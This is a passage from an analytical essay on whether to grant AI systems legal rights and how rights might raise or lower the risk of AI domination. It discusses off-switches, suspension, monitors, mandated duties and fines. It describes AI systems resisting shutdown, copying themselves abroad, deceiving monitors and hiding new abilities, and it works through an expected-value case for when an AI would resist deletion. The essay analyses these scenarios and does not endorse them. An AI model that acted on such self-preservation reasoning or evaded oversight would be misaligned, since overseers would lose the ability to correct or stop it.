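None of these estimates compares a world with AI rights to one without them. An overall forecast of domination already includes the forecaster's guess about whether AIs will get rights, and it is compatible with opposite views of what those rights would do. Suppose someone puts the risk of domination at 5% and the chance that AIs will get rights at 20%. She might think the risk is 4% without rights and 9% with them, or 6% without and 1% with. Weighted by the chance of rights, both pairs average to 5%.

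A better survey could ask forecasters for the chance of AI domination by 2100 if a large country grants AIs private law rights by 2035, and for the chance if no country does. The difference between the answers still might not be the effect of the rights. A country might grant rights because its AIs were already powerful enough to demand them, and AIs that powerful would be more likely to dominate there with or without the rights. Forecasters would need to imagine the same AIs in both cases.

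A single probability also hides how little evidence there is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three unseen sides. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the unseen sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Lohn recommends that policymakers separately assess the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome, and count the rest as ignorance.

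For moderate-power AIs, an expert might say that the evidence gives 15% support to the view that rights lower the risk and 10% to the view that they raise it, with 75% unknown. These figures are also invented. If the expert ignored the unknown part, as someone who gives one in three for the star does, the answer would become a 60% chance that rights help. A legislator who heard only the 60% might think the case for rights was modest but well supported.

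## Choosing limits on the rights granted

A legislator who finds that most of the evidence is missing still has to decide, because leaving the law alone is also a choice. She can refuse AIs any legal standing, grant them rights one at a time, insist on an off-switch, or attach duties to whatever she grants. Each option relies on some limit to AI power, so she needs to know which limit that is and how she would find out if she was wrong about it.

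### Refusing rights and keeping a human in charge

Chesterman thinks every state should refuse personhood for now. He expects it would leave no one answerable for the harm AIs do, although supporters say it would ensure that someone is. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should compensate the people it injured, even though the car owns nothing. AIs don't need personhood to do business either, because the law already accepts contracts that software makes for its user and binds the user even when the software makes a mistake. He would rather make developers keep their code traceable, supervise their systems closely and set money aside for damages.

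Companies have already tried to use rights to protect themselves in court. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law didn't apply because the chatbot was a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Elon Musk's xAI has told another court that the outputs of its chatbot, Grok, are protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. Neither company's chatbot had rights. The companies relied on their own rights or their users', so a ban on AI personhood wouldn't stop them from making such arguments again.

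Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a human control every AI system, that AIs be registered, and that their decisions be readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to escape liability. They also want developers to build "qualiaphobic" AI, systems with very little capacity for conscious experience. Hoel explains that denying these AIs personhood would then be morally consistent, since it would wrong nobody. But developers would need to know which designs can be conscious, and scientists don't agree on that.

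Refusing rights to AIs limits their power only if they need legal standing to become powerful. The software business in the earlier example largely does, because it can't keep its fees without an account of its own. A system that could steal money or persuade people to front for it would need legal standing much less.

Human control can also become a formality. Someone who approves 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. A regulator could test for this by mixing deliberately bad proposals with the AI's and counting how many the human rejects. If the human rejects almost none, the AI is making the decisions. Other signs that refusing rights to AI was failing would be injuries with nobody to sue, and systems that resist shutdown more often as they become more capable.

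### Granting rights one at a time

Leibo and colleagues take their model from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share resources such as irrigation systems. She and Edella Schlager showed that property is a bundle of rights, so a person may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues would divide personhood in the same way. They add that an AI must first be "addressable", meaning that a court can identify it and impose consequences on it. A company has a registered name and an office, and an AI could have an entry in a public register or a cryptographic address.

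A legislature could let each registered AI hold up to $100,000, solely to pay for damage it causes. Victims could claim compensation from this money, and if the arrangement went wrong, legislators would know which right to withdraw. But a million registered copies of one system could together hold $100 billion, so the cap would have to apply to all copies combined.

This approach relies on AIs gaining power slowly enough for legislators to notice, and on one right not leading to the next. It would be failing if registrations multiplied just after a cap took effect, or if judges began to cite the first right as a reason to grant a second.

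Alexander and colleagues counter that a law can become incoherent if it treats something as an object while people treat it as a person. For example, owners may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, which the law doesn't allow with objects. They lean towards giving some advanced future systems a legal identity, which means recognising them as natural persons, as a state usually does for a human by issuing a birth certificate. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Alexander and Simon cite, thinks company status does very little for an AI that really is a person, because a state can dissolve companies at will.

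Legal identity would suit AIs that deserve rights, but it would be the hardest grant for humans to correct. For someone worried about domination, it seems acceptable only if few systems qualify and humans can still stop any that become dangerous.

### Rights with an off-switch

Alexander and Simon argue that humans could do so lawfully. Their argument has five steps.

International treaties protect the human rights to life and security, and no state may ever permit genocide. A state can also break the law by failing to protect people from private killers, who would probably include AIs. Recognising AIs as persons would not cancel any of these duties.

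Alexander and Simon ask which AIs could become natural persons. A candidate might need to reason, govern itself, keep one identity over time and perhaps have feelings. They would also require it to be reliably inclined to act morally and able to keep promises. They don't think today's language models qualify.

They then define the right to continued existence, which would protect an AI's stored state and single identity and forbid permanent deletion. Suspending the AI with everything saved would preserve its state and identity and take away only its liberty, which governments routinely restrict. The AI would also lose less than a human detainee, who experiences the detention and ages during it.

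The fourth step is to balance the rights. Courts ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and whether a milder one would work just as well. If suspending an AI protects humans as well as deleting it would, a court can allow suspension and refuse deletion.

The last step is due process, the procedure a state must follow before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. American courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what the government needs. In an emergency, the government can postpone some of the procedure. So a trusted AI without personhood would watch the AI persons and immediately suspend any that showed published signs of danger. AI persons would also have to report dangerous tendencies in themselves. A board of humans and AIs would review each case,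 with an agent speaking for the suspended AI.

The more an AI stands to lose, the more the state would have to justify:

| Measure | What the AI loses | Closest human case | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency suspension | Liberty, briefly | Quarantine | Published signs of danger |
| Longer suspension | Liberty | Commitment to a psychiatric hospital | A board's decision, reviewed at intervals |
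| Retraining | Possibly its goals | Compulsory psychiatric treatment | The strictest scrutiny by courts |
| Permanent deletion | Its existence | The death penalty | A conviction for a grave crime |

Alexander and Simon admit that acting on predictions may be the most controversial part of the scheme. Suppose 100 of a million AI persons are dangerous, and the monitor catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Acting on those flags would mean suspending 99 dangerous AIs and 9,999 harmless ones. A state could perhaps defend that error rate if suspension is brief and reversible, but it could never defend deleting every AI the monitor flags.

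### Where the switch might fail

Bengio worried that a right to survive would leave little legal room to shut down a whole class of systems. Alexander and Simon's answer seems good for a single AI, at least if courts accept that suspension is not a kind of killing, but it is harder to apply to a class. If 10 million AIs shared a flaw and each review took an hour, 5,000 people would need a year of full-time work to finish the first round. Governments have quarantined whole ships and districts without giving each person a trial, so courts might allow group reviews, but each AI would then get less of the individual hearing it was promised.

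Alexander and Simon deal with the speed of AI by suspending first and reviewing later. That helps against an AI that would act before a judge had read the application, provided the monitor is as fast as the AI and the AI can't deceive it. It doesn't help with a copy that has already reached a server abroad. A court order would achieve nothing against an AI strong enough to defend its own hardware, but neither would a law that gave the AI no rights.

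The scheme therefore relies on AIs being too weak to defeat the switch or willing to accept it. Alexander and Simon hope that legal guarantees will make them willing. Suppose an AI values staying active at 100 and has a 30% chance of escaping if it resists, but humans will delete it if it fails. Resisting is then worth 30 and accepting deletion is worth nothing, so it resists. If humans would instead suspend it, with an 80% chance that someone later revives it, accepting is worth up to 80, and it has no reason to resist.

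That calculation works only if the revived AI still has the same goals. Alexander and Simon allow courts to order retraining, which Salib and Goldstein count as an attack in their model whenever it changes an AI's goals. If retraining were the usual response to misalignment, a misaligned AI might place almost no value on revival and resist being switched off. A system that humans can't align would probably never meet the requirements for personhood. Humans could then legally switch it off, but it would have no guarantee that gave it a reason to cooperate. Alexander and Simon accept that such systems would presumably resist.

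Governments could hold drills to look for failures. They could suspend AI systems without warning, check that every copy stopped, and restart them to confirm that nothing had changed. If a copy kept running, the switch would be too weak. If governments rarely restarted suspended AIs, other AIs would learn that suspension was in practice the same as deletion.

### Rights with duties

Salib and Goldstein would withhold three rights even from AIs that are allowed to own property. AIs would have no right to improve themselves, because doing so could suddenly shift the balance of power, and no right to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber people. They would also have no general right to privacy, because they could use it to hide new abilities.

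AIs that got private law rights would have duties in return. They would be barred from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving their own capabilities without human oversight. The law might also forbid them to get better at certain tasks that humans still do best, so that they kept a reason to trade with humans. To help regulators enforce these duties, AIs might have to log what they used their computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of their weights.

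Salib and Goldstein argue that such duties would work only if AIs had rights, because an AI with savings and a business has something to lose. They would base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI to become ungovernable, rather than on the harm done, because buying weapons may harm nobody at first.

Such penalties would have to be very large. To deter an AI that cares only about its expected wealth, a fine must exceed the gain from the offence divided by the chance of getting caught. If a secret upgrade is worth $50 million to an AI and regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must be more than $500 million. An AI that owns only $100 million can't pay that, so regulators would have to catch more than half of all offenders or threaten to take away its right to trade in addition to fining it. Fines therefore work best on rich AIs, which are also the most dangerous if they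 refuse to pay.

Milei's proposal for non-human corporations shows how AI can be granted rights without matching duties. He told Harari that the authorities could fine or dissolve these companies, but Daily Maverick reports that his plan includes a pledge to keep AI wholly unregulated. Ordinary laws against fraud and theft would presumably still apply, but no rule would stop an AI from secretly improving itself.

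This option relies on AI power growing slowly and visibly enough for regulators to keep up. The first signs of failure would be computing power missing from the logs, or independent tests finding abilities that an AI had not reported. Neither would reveal a gradual loss of human power, because AIs could obey all these duties and still end up owning most of the economy. To guard against that, legislators would have to add a tax or a cap on AI wealth and publish AIs' share of wealth every year.

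Salib and Goldstein also suggest keeping humans strong enough that AIs would lose a lot by attacking them. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help. A system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency might also help, since this would hurt AIs much more than people. However, the system could go off by mistake, or a hostile government could trigger it.

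### How early to grant rights

Salib and Goldstein think AIs should have private law rights no later than when the first moderate-power system exists. Nobody is likely to know exactly when that will be, and Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late. The best time might be as soon as AIs can reliably use the rights for their own benefit. Most US states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains, and AIs sometimes do too. Salib and Goldstein cite a case in which a customer talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

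Granting AIs rights while they are still weak would also convincingly show that humans intend to trade with them, because humans would be giving up the power to make them work without pay.

The best objection Salib and Goldstein can think of is that granting the rights may be irreversible, because AIs would become part of everyday life and people might never agree to withdraw them. They reply that the reason for withdrawing the rights would probably be something terrifying, such as a failed AI takeover, and that people would unite after it. They add that overriding the rights for the sake of human safety would be less of a wrong if the state had granted them for that same reason.

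This is a fair reply about takeovers, though it assumes that the first attempt fails. It doesn't work for gradual disempowerment, which might never involve a frightening event, even as growing dependence on AI-owned firms made repeal harder.

The reply is also in tension with the rest of their argument. If humans could easily take the rights back, AIs would have less reason to trust humans. Salib and Goldstein make much the same complaint about protections alone. They could answer that trade gives humans a reason to keep their word. A legislature could help by writing the conditions for withdrawal into the original law. For example, the rights might continue unless AIs' share of national wealth passed 5%. AIs would then know what to avoid, and humans would not have to wait for a disaster before withdrawing the rights. The safeguard would fail if the share passed 5% and the legislature raised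 the limit instead of withdrawing the rights.

### When safety and welfare conflict

All these limits restrict AIs for the sake of humans. If some AIs can suffer or have other interests of their own, the restrictions might wrong them. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, with Toni Sims, point out that safety researchers confine, deceive, watch, alter and shut down AI systems. Doing the same to humans would raise serious ethical questions. They conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong and recommend looking for measures that serve both, while preparing for the conflicts that remain.

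One such measure is to save a system's weights when its owner retires it. Anthropic has promised to do this for every model it releases publicly, at least for as long as the company exists. Other conflicts are harder to avoid. For example, safety testers may have to deceive a system, because a system that knows about the test could behave well only until the test ends.

Developers might also train AIs not to mind being switched off, or even to want it. That would remove much of the danger and, on the face of it, the wrong in switching them off. But in a 2026 draft of his book *Humanlike*, quoted by Alexander and Simon, Schwitzgebel writes that designing persons to value their lives lightly arguably makes things worse.

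Supporters and critics of AI welfare also disagree about its effect on safety. Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos puede ser catastrófico* reports that some experts think AIs would be safer with a moral compass based on a belief in their own consciousness. Suleyman says that AIs told to think they have feelings and rights would be even harder to control. Developers could test part of this by telling some copies of a model that they may have interests of their own, telling other copies that they have none, and comparing how often each group resists shutdown.

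Schwitzgebel advises against creating "debatable persons", his term for systems about whose personhood reasonable people can starkly disagree. If people treat such a system as property, they may be enslaving someone, but if they give it full rights, they may sacrifice human interests for something that feels nothing. He and Mara Garza have therefore proposed that developers build only systems that clearly lack the moral status of a person or clearly have it. Hoel and Aguirre's call for AI that is unlikely to be conscious amounts to the first half of this policy.

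The policy would be hard to enforce because people would also disagree about which systems are debatable. Regulators could consult a panel of experts before a system's release and treat deep disagreement as a reason to block the release. But avoiding debatable persons would address only the moral case for rights. A system that clearly felt nothing could still compete for clients and resist shutdown, and Salib and Goldstein's case for giving it a bank account would be just as strong.
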